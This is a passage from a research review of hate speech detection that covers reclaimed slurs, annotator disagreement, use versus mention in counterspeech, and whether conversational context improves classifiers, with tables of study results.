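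The annotation also shows that a speaker's identity is hard to infer from a sentence. Thirty-three volunteers from the community labelled part of the collection. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement with the main annotator was 0.79 on whether the word had its slang sense and 0.66 on whether the sentence was harmful, but only 0.22 on whether the author was in-group.

### Disagreement within the targeted groups

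If outsiders misjudge reclaimed slurs, members of the targeted group could label them instead. When Dorn and colleagues tried this, agreement was high (0.80) for in-group authors. But their annotators worked from a written definition, and the researchers removed 88 texts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless. Chance and colleagues gave their annotators more freedom and found much less agreement.

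The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts from X that contained the f-slur, the n-slur or the b-word, and added examples from existing datasets. They selected texts that Detoxify had scored either very high or very low as attacks on identity, and drew 100 for each slur. They recruited 21 annotators through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work on AI. Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they annotated.

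The annotators first assumed that the post's author was in-group and classified the use as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. They then dropped this assumption and said whether the word was derogatory, whom it was directed at and in what context it appeared. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the author was in-group, and if the author was an outsider. The percentages below are shares of all answers.

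| | f-slur | b-word | n-slur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Would report if the author is in-group | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Would report if the author is an outsider | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Agreement: type of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Agreement: derogatory or not | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Agreement: report an in-group author | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement: report an outsider | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

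The author's supposed identity changed many answers, especially for the f-slur and the n-slur. But no agreement score exceeded 0.33. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>,

where D<sub>o</sub> is how often annotators disagreed and D<sub>e</sub> is how often they would disagree by chance. For the b-word, 68% of answers called the use derogatory, so two answers picked at random would differ about 43% of the time. An alpha of 0.33 means that two annotators judging the same post differed about 29% of the time, and this was the question with the highest agreement. On whether to report an outsider's use of the n-slur, two annotators differed on slightly more than half the posts.

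Some of this disagreement comes from the study's design. The annotators had no training and saw no profiles or threads. Two of them labelled a tweet about a "lemonade moment" differently because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. The questions also did not allow for posts in which the b-word meant a dog or the f-slur meant a cigarette, and annotators left nearly 12% of the b-word answers blank. Clearer instructions and more context would probably have raised agreement.

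The sample is also too small, and too concentrated among people who know AI research, to show how divided any community is. Chance and colleagues do not claim that it is representative. It is enough to refute the assumption they set out to test, that any few members of a group will give the same answers.

A developer can still label every post by majority vote, but the label then depends on who voted. Suppose 60% of a community would leave a post up and 40% would report it. A panel of nine people chosen at random would vote to report it about 27% of the time. A much larger panel would nearly always find the true majority, but its single label would not show that 40% of the community disagrees. Whether a flag on such a post counts as a false positive therefore depends partly on whose judgement the developer adopts. Chance and Chang later used the same 300 posts to test whether written definitions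 help language models.

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's identity-attack scores. For each post, they took the absolute difference between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post, then averaged these differences over the 100 posts for each slur. A smaller average means Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' answers.

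| | In-group author | Outside author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f-slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-slur | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective's scores were closer to the judgements about an outsider for two of the three slurs, the n-slur and the f-slur. The difference for the f-slur is too small to be meaningful. One of the largest mismatches for that word was a remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, in which it meant "cigarettes". The difference for the n-slur is large. Perspective gave every post containing the n-slur a score of at least 0.40, however friendly the post was. It receives no information about authors, so in effect it scored everyone who used the word as an outsider.

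### Adding the community

Telling the classifier where a comment appeared can supply some of the missing context. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, by the team behind the Reddit slur corpus, tested this by training three versions of BERT to separate derogatory comments from the rest. One version received only the comment's text, a second also received the subreddit's name, and a third received both plus the names of the five most similar subreddits.

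To find similar subreddits, the researchers counted how many active users each pair of communities shared, based on public Reddit comments up to September 2019. An algorithm turned the counts into a list of 150 numbers for each subreddit, called an embedding, so that communities with similar users got similar numbers. To test the embeddings, the researchers added the one for a city to the one for a sport and looked for the local team. For example, Boston plus hockey gave the Boston Bruins subreddit. The right team was among the five nearest results in 81% of these tests. Supportive forums for gay users had embeddings close to one another, as did racist forums.

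The table shows the share of each kind of comment that the classifiers labelled derogatory. The first row is recall, and the others are false-positive rates.

| Actual use | Text only | With subreddit name | With name and similar subreddits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derogatory | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Reclaimed | 47.2% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Quoted, discussed or otherwise non-derogatory | 10.3% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
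| Homonym | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

Giving the classifier the subreddit's name reduced false positives for every harmless use without lowering recall. The gain was largest for reclaimed slurs, although only 42 fewer of the 553 reclaimed comments were flagged, and about two in five still were. Adding the embeddings as well made almost no difference, probably because 8% of the subreddits supplied 80% of the comments, so most of the important names were already in BERT's training data.

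For the same reason, the result may not carry over to unfamiliar communities. The researchers split each subreddit's comments evenly between training and test data, so the classifier could learn how often slurs were derogatory in each forum. The name of a new forum would be much less useful to it. Even on a familiar forum, the classifier learns an average, so it could miss abuse from a visitor to a supportive community. Some of the labels are also doubtful because the annotators didn't see the users' histories or the threads.

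### Adding the author's biography

A more direct approach is to give the classifier information about a post's author. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition for detecting reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in Italian, Spanish and English posts, tested this approach. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) describes the data and the results of the 19 teams. Five native speakers labelled each of the 4,983 posts, and the organisers balanced these groups by gender and by whether the annotators identified as LGBTQ+. Teams could submit systems that used only the text and, for Italian and Spanish, systems that also used the author's profile biography. The English data had no biographies.

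| | Italian | Spanish | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labelled as reclaimed | 346 | 221 | 147 |
| Annotator agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best score, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Best score, text and biography | 0.902 | 0.738 | – |

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed uses and the F1 for all others. Adding biographies hardly changed the best scores for Italian and lowered them for Spanish, although the organisers had expected biographies to help. Of the 24 systems listed in versions with and without biographies, including the organisers' own baselines, 15 did worse with them. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.15. Teams whose scores fell pointed out that many biographies contain only something like "Music lover" or "Madrid".

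This is weaker evidence against author information than it first appears. Ferrando and colleagues had searched for posts that contained both an LGBTQ+ term and a word suggesting pride, so the text alone often held enough clues. In the Italian test data, some spellings of one slur appeared only in reclaimed uses. Biographies might matter more for posts without such clues. The macro score can also hide poor performance on reclaimed uses. One text-only system, described in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026), scored 0.62 on English, with an F1 of 0.93 for other uses and only 0.31 for reclaimed ones. It found about a third of the reclaimed uses, and about 70% of the posts it labeled reclaimed were not.

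These scores also don't translate into false-positive rates for harmful language, because the "not reclaimed" class includes insults as well as many posts that use "trans" or "gay" as ordinary descriptions. Some labels are questionable too. One English post labelled as reclaimed is by somebody who uses the t-slur only when working on cars, a use that counts as a homonym in Kurrek and colleagues' scheme.

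The competition provides little evidence about how newer language models perform, because most teams trained contextual encoders. The winning English system combined Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with a structured list of reclaimed terms, but encoders or simpler classifiers won most of the other contests.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 guess from each tweet and its author's biography whether the person seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or support it. They then trained an encoder to reproduce these guesses and combined it with a second encoder trained to detect reclamation. In their development tests, the combined model had a macro F1 of 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single encoder that read the tweet and biography directly. These differences were within the variation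 between runs, so the extra step brought no measurable benefit.

### Objections to using identity

Even if author information improved accuracy, collecting it could harm the people it was meant to protect. Dorn and colleagues point out that publicly classifying someone as trans can endanger a person who conceals this for safety. Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities to improve detection because it supports surveillance. Tedeschini and Fasulo say in the notes to their code that they do not endorse using their encoder to identify or expose anyone as LGBTQ+, but their method requires a model to guess whether each author in the training data is LGBTQ+. Using a subreddit's name is less intrusive because it describes where a comment appeared rather than who wrote it, although forum membership can also reveal something about the author.

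Information about the speaker's identity is also often missing. One Spanish tweet in MultiPRIDE uses a reclaimed slur, but its author's biography mentions only a profession and a Colombian city. A system that excuses self-described members of a group would still flag people like this author, who may have good reasons for leaving their sexuality out of a public profile.

Self-descriptions can also be false. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* notes that people may misstate their age to see adult material. Similarly, if a platform were known to excuse slurs from anyone with a rainbow flag in their biography, abusive users would have a reason to add one. MultiPRIDE could not measure this, because the users in its dataset wrote their biographies before any such rule could have influenced them.

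It is also not always clear who belongs to the relevant group. One trans person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed does not reclaim the f-slur and considers it a word for gay men who are not trans. A system that recorded this person only as "LGBTQ+" would treat them as an insider.

Knowing that a speaker belongs to the targeted group is not enough to tell what they meant. DeepSeek judged about 40% of the authors in Tedeschini and Fasulo's data to be affiliated with the group, but only 19% of the Italian tweets and 15% of the Spanish ones were reclaimed uses. Even if affiliated authors wrote every reclaimed tweet, most of their tweets in the collection were something else, such as plain descriptions or criticism of their own community. People can also use a slur to attack others in their own group. Chance and colleagues' annotators would have reported between 24% and 41% of the posts even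 assuming the author was in-group, so a rule that excused every in-group author would let through many posts that group members want reported.

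## Quotation and counterspeech

People inside and outside a targeted group may repeat hateful words to answer, report or study them, and detectors have often flagged what they write. In the first HateCheck tests, Perspective and both BERT classifiers flagged most of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply this distinction to hateful claims such as "Jews are born greedy". The table compares that claim with three harmless texts that repeat the same words.

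| Text | What the writer does |
| --- | --- |
| "Jews are born greedy." | Makes the claim |
| "The idea that Jews are born greedy is a medieval stereotype." | Repeats the claim to rebut it |
| "A man on the bus told me that Jews are born greedy, and nobody objected." | Reports hearing it |
| "In 'Jews are born greedy', the word 'born' presents a prejudice as a fact of biology." | Analyses the wording |

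Only the first writer uses the claim. Gligorić and colleagues count the others as mentioning it because they attribute the words to somebody else or discuss them as words. This sense of "mention" is broad, since "Jews are born greedy" keeps its ordinary meaning in the rebuttal, though the writer doesn't assert it. The broad sense suits detection, which needs to establish whether the writer endorses the claim.

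Counterspeech does not always involve mention. In an example from *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), somebody answers "Muslims conceived the slave trade" by pointing out that slavery is much older than Islam, which rebuts the claim without repeating it. The bus passenger, by contrast, repeats a claim without answering anybody.

All four texts in the table contain an identity term next to an insult, a combination that a hate speech classifier learns to associate with hate. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a weight for each word and converts the total *x* into a probability of hate, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). It starts from −2, then adds 1.2 for "Jews", 1.6 for "greedy" and 0.4 for "born". The hateful claim has a total of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. If "medieval" and "stereotype" have weights of −0.2 and −0.3, and the other words have none, the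 rebuttal has a total of 0.7 and a probability of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags both. More negative weights for those two words would stop it from flagging the rebuttal, but it would then also miss hateful text that uses the same words, such as "It's no medieval stereotype: Jews are born greedy".

A contextual encoder uses word order, so it could learn that "the idea that" changes who is making the claim. But its training data may contain few examples of this, because people mention hateful language less often than they use it, and in informal writing they often leave out the quotation marks. The labels can also be wrong. Gligorić and colleagues point out that annotation projects typically ask whether a text contains hateful language. A rebuttal that quotes an insult does, so an annotator who takes the question literally will label the rebuttal hateful.

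### Tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Gligorić and colleagues tested models on pairs of texts, each a harmful statement and a reply that challenges it. The hate speech pairs came from two collections with replies by human experts. The misinformation pairs, many of them about COVID-19 vaccines, combined social media posts with replies by other users or recruited participants. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts and confirmed that the statements used the shared words and the replies mentioned them.

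The researchers first asked three OpenAI models, all now old, whether each text used harmful language or mentioned it.

| Model | Hate speech: replies mistaken for use | Hate speech: statements mistaken for mention | Misinformation: replies mistaken for use | Misinformation: statements mistaken for mention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0% | 14.8% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 20.0% | 8.1% | 49.8% |
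| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.4% | 23.4% | 3.9% |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors on average, but it misclassified at least a fifth of the replies as use. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely made that error, partly because it labeled text as "mention" so often that it also mislabeled half of the real misinformation.

In a second test, the same models and several trained classifiers judged whether each text was hateful or, for the other pairs, whether it was misinformation. A false positive here is a reply that a system flagged as harmful.

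| System | Hate speech: false-positive rate | Hate speech: statements missed | Misinformation: false-positive rate | Misinformation: statements missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% | – | – |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% | – | – |
| RoBERTa fake news classifier | – | – | 97.9% | 5.1% |
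| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 19.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 8.0% |

The hate speech rates in this table all correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 90, so GPT-4's 8.9% is probably eight replies. With counts this small, the ranking of the best systems is uncertain, but GPT-4 clearly flagged some legitimate counterspeech.

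GPT-4 flagged fewer replies as hateful than it had mistaken for use, so mistaking a mention for use did not always lead to a false positive. But the two errors tended to occur together. Across both topics, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use and 4.5% of those it had correctly recognised as mentions. For hate speech alone, the figures were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined result doesn't prove that confusing use with mention causes false positives, because obscure wording could cause both errors.

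How often the models flagged text also depended on the group it discussed. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of counterspeech about Jewish people, 4.8% of that about Muslims and 0.8% of that about migrants. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates differed in a similar way, and it also flagged 98% of the hateful statements about Jewish people but only 54% of those about migrants. It seems to have called texts about Jewish people hateful more readily, whether the texts attacked or defended them.

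For misinformation, Gligorić and colleagues compared the words used in replies that models flagged with those used in replies that models did not flag. They conclude that vaccine terms such as "mRNA" made errors more likely, while strong words of disagreement such as "lying" made them less likely. However, their formula defines the two groups of replies the other way round, so it is unclear which words went with errors.

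### Prompts that teach the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt. The first added five worked examples: three hateful statements and two replies that repeat and condemn such statements. The second told the model that a text is not hateful if it only mentions hateful language to debunk it. The third combined the examples with a fuller instruction and had the model reason step by step, deciding whether the language was used or mentioned before classifying the text. The prompts for misinformation followed the same pattern. The table shows GPT-4's results.

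| Prompt | Hate speech: false-positive rate | Hate speech: recall | Misinformation: false-positive rate | Misinformation: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 8.9% | 80% | 10.2% | 92% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 79–80% | 5.3% | 86% |
| With instruction | 5.4% | 79–80% | 7.3% | 90% |
| With both and step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 78% | 4.2% | 90% |

Two of the recall figures are ranges because the published rates and the published changes disagree slightly.

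The combined prompt reduced false positives on hate speech by 83% and on misinformation by 59%, while recall fell by only about two points. This is better evidence than the overlap in errors that the distinction matters, because the researchers changed the prompt and kept the task the same. But the combined prompt worked less well with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cut false positives on misinformation by 73% but also cut recall by 27%, from about 86% to 63%. A weaker model may apply the exemption for mentions to texts that are harmful.

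Both harmless examples in the prompt explicitly condemn prejudice, as does much of the counterspeech in the test, so GPT-4 may partly have learned to look for condemnation. The exemption covers only debunking, so it would not clearly protect the passenger reporting what a man said on the bus.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested a broader exemption in *To Jev or Not?*, with mixed results. Their definition of hate speech excludes attacks that a writer quotes, reports, discusses or rejects without endorsing them. They gave it to seven systems that choose between fixed answers. Compared with no definition, it changed macro-F1 on HateCheck by −2.3 to +5.4 points. The definition also exempts profanity and general insults, so the changes may have little to do with quotation.

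They also tried asking about the writer's stance separately. On a collection of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, one question was whether the writer intended the attack rather than just reporting or rejecting it. The small model Laya often answered "no" for hateful texts, and its recall fell from 55% to 28%. With the same questions, the commercial model Jev caught 112 more hateful texts than before. Asking explicitly about the distinction therefore helps only if the model can answer reliably.

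### Results from 2026

Some of the newest models score very highly on the full HateCheck suite. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol reached a macro-F1 of 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. Both had received a definition with an instruction to judge counterspeech by its meaning rather than its wording.

Those two scores do not show how well the GPT models handle quotation. A model that caught every hateful case in HateCheck could flag about 75 harmless ones and still score 0.976. If all 75 were among the 173 sentences that quote hate, its error rate on those sentences would be 43%. The GPT models' actual rate is probably far lower.

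HateCheck's quotations all appear in short, explicit condemnations, so even a perfect score would not show that a classifier can handle quotations in testimony, journalism or teaching material. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) report that trained classifiers gave high hate scores to harmless tweets that quoted or mentioned hate. GPT-5.1 also flagged many harmless tweets in their study, but they did not break down its errors by type, so it is unknown how many involved quotation.

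### Approving quotation and quotation marks as cover

A model that labels every mention of a hateful claim harmless would also miss people who quote hate because they agree with it. Gligorić and colleagues' tests could not detect this problem, because every text in their data that mentions a harmful claim also opposes it. In "My grandfather always said that Jews are born greedy, and he was right," the writer attributes the claim to someone else but also endorses it. A detector should therefore check whether the writer endorses the claim, not just whether the writer attributes it to someone else. Without "and he was right", even a careful human reader may not be able to tell whether the writer agrees.

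Quotation marks do not reliably indicate a quotation. In "These 'refugees' are all criminals", the marks imply that the people are not really refugees, which adds to the contempt. A writer can also put their own insult in quotation marks so that they can deny responsibility for it.

In Gligorić and colleagues' tests, quotation marks did not make GPT-4 less likely to flag counterspeech either. Among replies to hate speech, it flagged two of the seven that contained quotation marks (29%) and six of the 83 that did not (7%). The researchers suggest that people quote word for word when the original language is especially severe, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference. Among replies to misinformation, the rates were 25% and 10%, with only about 20 replies containing quotation marks.

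Paschalides and colleagues' written criteria for HateCheck don't automatically exempt a quotation if the result is still abusive. This rule is sensible, but the model still has to recognise the abuse. Hartmann and colleagues read hateful comments that commercial moderation services had missed and found that some had passed as counterspeech. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use counterspeech to harass political opponents, and that protecting it could let some of this harassment through.

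A slur can hurt readers even when a writer quotes it in a sincere condemnation. People disagree about whether quoting one in full is acceptable when an abbreviation would do.

### Quotations that depend on the thread

Suppose someone posts only the words "Jews are born greedy", in quotation marks. The post may express disgust if it appears below a news story about a politician who said this, but it is more likely to be an insult if it appears below a story about a Jewish banker's fraud trial. A detector that receives only the text of the post must give it the same score in both places.

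*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) notes that most working definitions require counterspeech to be a reply to a hateful comment. The text alone may therefore not show that something is counterspeech. One reply in Gligorić and colleagues' data begins "What do you mean by being forced fed?" It answers a complaint about schools teaching children about Islam, but mentions neither Islam nor schools. The study's prompts included only the reply, and leaving out the message it answered may have caused some of the models' errors.

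## Whether the preceding conversation improves detection

Some posts make sense only as replies, so a detector that also receives the earlier messages should in principle make fewer mistakes. Tests of this idea have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers have asked two different questions: whether earlier messages change how people judge a post, and whether they help a classifier match people's judgements. People may need the thread to judge a post even when giving it to a classifier doesn't improve detection.

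Context here means earlier messages in the same conversation, not information about the author or the community. In most studies, the only context is the parent message, the one a post replies to.

### Labels and inputs

Context can enter a study at two points: when annotators label the texts and when the classifier judges them. This gives four combinations.

| | Classifier sees the text only | Classifier also sees the conversation |
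| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators saw the text only | A | B |
| Annotators also saw the conversation | C | D |

Most datasets allow only A. To find out what the conversation adds for a classifier, researchers need to compare C with D, because only the input changes between them. Between A and D, the labels change too.

Comparing A with B cannot show that understanding the conversation helps. In an example from *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021), a Twitter user jokes about phoning someone to ask, with a swear word, why they are ignoring an email. Another user plays along, using the same swear word to reply that they are hanging up now. An annotator who sees only the reply may label it abusive, and a classifier that reads the thread and correctly calls the reply harmless would then be marked wrong.

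In symbols, if the label *y* depends only on the text *x*, then for any conversation *c*

P(*y* | *x*, *c*) = P(*y* | *x*).

A classifier that already uses the text as well as possible therefore gains nothing from the conversation, though a weaker one might gain a little if the earlier messages help it guess the topic.

### How context changes people's judgements

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of crowd workers label 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, using Perspective's definition of toxicity. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw its parent comment and the title of the discussion. The comment "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" looked toxic alone, but it replied to someone worried that people could misread the flame on a gay pride emblem.

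The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four became harmless, so the toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4%. In a larger test, workers labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments as toxic without context, and 1.5% of 10,000 different comments as toxic with it.

Later papers report the direction of this effect differently. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) write in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* that the 2020 study found fewer toxic comments when annotators saw the parent comment, while Menini and colleagues write that it found more. The 2020 figures support Menini and colleagues' description in both samples.

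Xenos and colleagues found that showing annotators the context lowered their toxicity ratings more often than it raised them. They took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, each already labelled by ten annotators without context, and had five new annotators label each post with its parent comment shown. The share of annotators who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. Most of these shifts were too small to change the majority label, which differed for only 5.3% of posts.

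The drop was much larger on Twitter. Menini and colleagues took 8,018 tweets from the second dataset that Sap and colleagues had studied, all with at least one earlier tweet still online. Crowd workers labelled them with the earlier tweets in view, and about three months later the same pool of workers labelled them without. Workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) as abusive without context and 800 (10%) with it.

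Context also weakened the link between swearing and abuse. Menini and colleagues measured this link with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no properties, which was 0.77 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the thread. Part of this drop is arithmetical, because phi cannot reach 1 unless the two properties are equally common. For example, if 18% of tweets contained profanity and 10% were abusive, phi could not exceed 0.71. But 0.39 is far below that limit, so workers who saw the thread must have labelled many tweets with profanity as not abusive.

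Menini and colleagues also report that workers called fewer tweets abusive when the thread was longer. In their counts, this was true even when workers didn't see the thread, although showing it removed a larger share of the abusive labels for longer threads than for shorter ones.

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Abusive without context | Abusive with context | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
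| 1 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 47% |
| 6 or more | 14.1% | 6.2% | 56% |

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found that 38.3% of labels changed when annotators could see the parent comment. They collected 6,846 Reddit comments by searching for hateful words in the comment or its parent, and annotators labelled each comment as hate, counterspeech or neutral. One reply used an insult to suggest that if women treated the other person badly, that person might be the problem. The reply looked hateful on its own, but annotators who saw that the parent comment called women stupid labelled it counterspeech.

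Counterspeech was particularly hard to recognise from the comment's text alone. Of the comments labelled counterspeech with the parent in view, 55.1% had looked neutral without it and 18.7% had looked hateful. Yu and colleagues discuss these figures as changes in the opposite direction, away from counterspeech, but only the reading given here fits the overall figure of 38.3%.

### Why the direction differs between studies

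The results look less contradictory when texts that seem harmful on their own are considered separately from those that seem harmless. Figures for the second and third studies below are approximate because they are calculated from published totals and percentages.

| Study | Harmful alone, not harmful in context | Not harmful alone, harmful in context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 4 of 11 (36%) | 9 of 239 (4%) |
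| Menini and colleagues | 870 of 1,472 (59%) | 200 of 6,546 (3%) |
| Yu and colleagues (hate only) | 36% | 16% |

In all three studies, context was much more likely to change the label of a text that looked harmful alone than of one that looked harmless. But the effect on the total number of harmful labels also depended on how many texts of each kind there were. On Wikipedia, harmless-looking comments outnumbered toxic-looking ones by about 22 to 1. Context changed the labels of only 4% of the harmless-looking comments and 36% of the toxic-looking ones, but more labels changed to toxic than to harmless, so the total rose. On Twitter the ratio was about 4 to 1, and the total fell.

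The middle column also suggests that someone who flags posts without reading the thread will produce many false positives. But the percentages overstate the effect of context, because labels also change for other reasons. When neither group saw context, the original annotators labelled 1,931 of the 8,018 tweets hateful or abusive, and the new annotators labelled 1,472. Different instructions and annotators changed the total by about two-thirds as much as context did. Xenos and colleagues also compared old labels with new ones from different annotators, so some of the fall they found may not be due to the parent.

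Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined why labels in the Twitter study changed when context was added. One of them read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed and judged that the context was needed in 55% of cases. In 21% the label given without context was wrong, in 10% the label given with context was wrong, and in 14% the tweet was unclear either way. By this count, about 590 of the 8,018 tweets, or 7%, depended on their context. A second reader might have sorted the cases differently.

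### Null results

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tested classifiers, varying the training labels and the input but always evaluating against labels made with context. The table shows the AUC for a small recurrent network and for BERT.

| Classifier and input | Trained on labels made without context | Trained on labels made with context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network, comment only | 56.5% | 56.4% |
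| Recurrent network, comment and parent | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| BERT, comment only | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| BERT, parent encoded by a separate network | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| BERT, parent and comment joined | 73.3% | 73.5% |

Neither change helped consistently, and the standard errors ranged from 1.3 to 3.9 points. Two systems trained on larger collections scored higher when they received the parent and comment as one text, but the gains were not statistically significant. Perspective rose from 79.3% to 81.9%, and a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments rose from 78.1% to 81.7%.

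The test could easily have missed a real benefit. Only 1.5% of the comments labelled with context were toxic, so each test set of 2,000 contained about 30 toxic comments. The training sets contained about 90 toxic comments with one kind of label and 35 with the other, which are very few examples for learning how replies relate to their parent comments.

Menini and colleagues found that BERT did much worse when both it and the workers had context. When both saw only the tweet, BERT found 86.5% of the abusive tweets with 79.1% precision. When both also had context, with one earlier tweet included in BERT's input, it found 51.7% with 64.3% precision. The false-positive rate was 4.8% without context and 3.0% with it. Supplying more of the thread made no significant difference.

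This compares A with D, so the lower F1 and lower false-positive rate don't show what effect the extra input had. Menini and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of abusive tweets in both conditions, and the gap in F1 remained, so class size was not the cause. But the labels made with context are also harder to predict, because swearing no longer reliably indicates abuse. Measured against those labels, a classifier that perfectly reproduced the judgements of people who saw only the tweet would have had a precision of about 41% and a false-positive rate of 12%. BERT with context did better on both measures, but it might have done as well without context by learning from the new labels that swearing is often harmless.

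Anuchitanukul and colleagues later made the missing comparison of C with D. They used a corrected version of the same tweets and the Contextual Abuse Dataset, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by annotators who could see the conversation. They trained BERT either on the text alone or on the text joined to the earlier messages. The table shows false-positive rates.

| Test texts | Text only | Text joined to conversation |
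| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets | 31% | 36% |
| Tweets whose label had changed with context | 71% | 78% |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 18% | 14% |

Joining the conversation to the text produced more false positives on the tweets where the conversation should have helped most. It reduced false positives on the Reddit comments, but F1 there also fell, from 0.511 to 0.478, so the classifier must have missed more abuse. The 31% is far higher than we would expect on ordinary tweets, because Anuchitanukul and colleagues deliberately included many tweets with changed labels in the test set. If all 395 changed tweets in the second row are among the 956 in the first, they account for more than nine in ten of the text-only classifier's false positives.

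### Reported gains

The clearest positive result comes from Yu and colleagues, who also compared C with D. They trained RoBERTa with and without the parent as input, on comments whose annotators had seen the parent. Adding the parent raised the average F1 over the three labels from 0.58 to 0.61, and from 0.61 to 0.64 when the classifiers also had additional training data, including examples of agreement and disagreement. The published significance tests compare the classifiers that had both the parent and additional training with one that had neither, so they do not isolate the parent's effect.

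The gain for hate speech came entirely from recall, which rose from 55% to 62% while precision stayed at 56%. For every 100 hateful comments, the classifier without the parent comment would catch 55 and wrongly flag about 43 others. With the parent comment, it would catch 62 and wrongly flag about 49. An operator who wanted fewer false positives would be worse off, even though F1 improved. Context did raise precision for the "counterspeech" label, from 41% to 52%.

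Yu and colleagues read the errors that disappeared when the classifier was also given the parent comment. In 48% of them, the comment alone did not contain enough information, as when "they" refers to women mentioned in the parent comment. Another 27% involved negation, and 19% involved sarcasm or irony.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues improved detection by encoding the earlier messages separately from the text being classified and combining the results at the end. Their best method raised F1 from 0.403 to 0.413 on the tweets, and from 0.194 to 0.220 on the tweets with changed labels. The paper's discussion gives gains of 0.14 and 0.17, which don't match its results table. On the Contextual Abuse Dataset, a different method was best, raising F1 from 0.511 to 0.525.

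Context helped more with the abusive comments in that dataset that annotators said they could not judge without it. The published F1 scores imply that the text-only classifier caught 39% of these comments and the best classifier with context caught 52%. Every comment in this subset is abusive, so these results don't measure false positives.

Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, summarise two other positive studies. Pérez and colleagues (2023) added news headlines and earlier comments, which raised F1 by 2 points for separating hateful from harmless text and by 6 points for sorting text into several categories. Markov and Daelemans (2022) gained 6 points on a different task, identifying whom the hate targeted in Facebook comments about migrants. Bourgeade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Humans Need Context, What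 About Machines?*, add that the Facebook study found the original post and the earlier comments that people had marked as relevant useful, but not the immediately preceding comment. These F1 gains could have come from fewer false positives, fewer misses or both.

### Different ways of supplying the conversation

The choice of method might explain why some studies found gains and others did not. Bourgeade and colleagues compared three methods on five tasks:

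- In concatenation, one encoder reads the earlier message and the text as a single input, with a separator between them.
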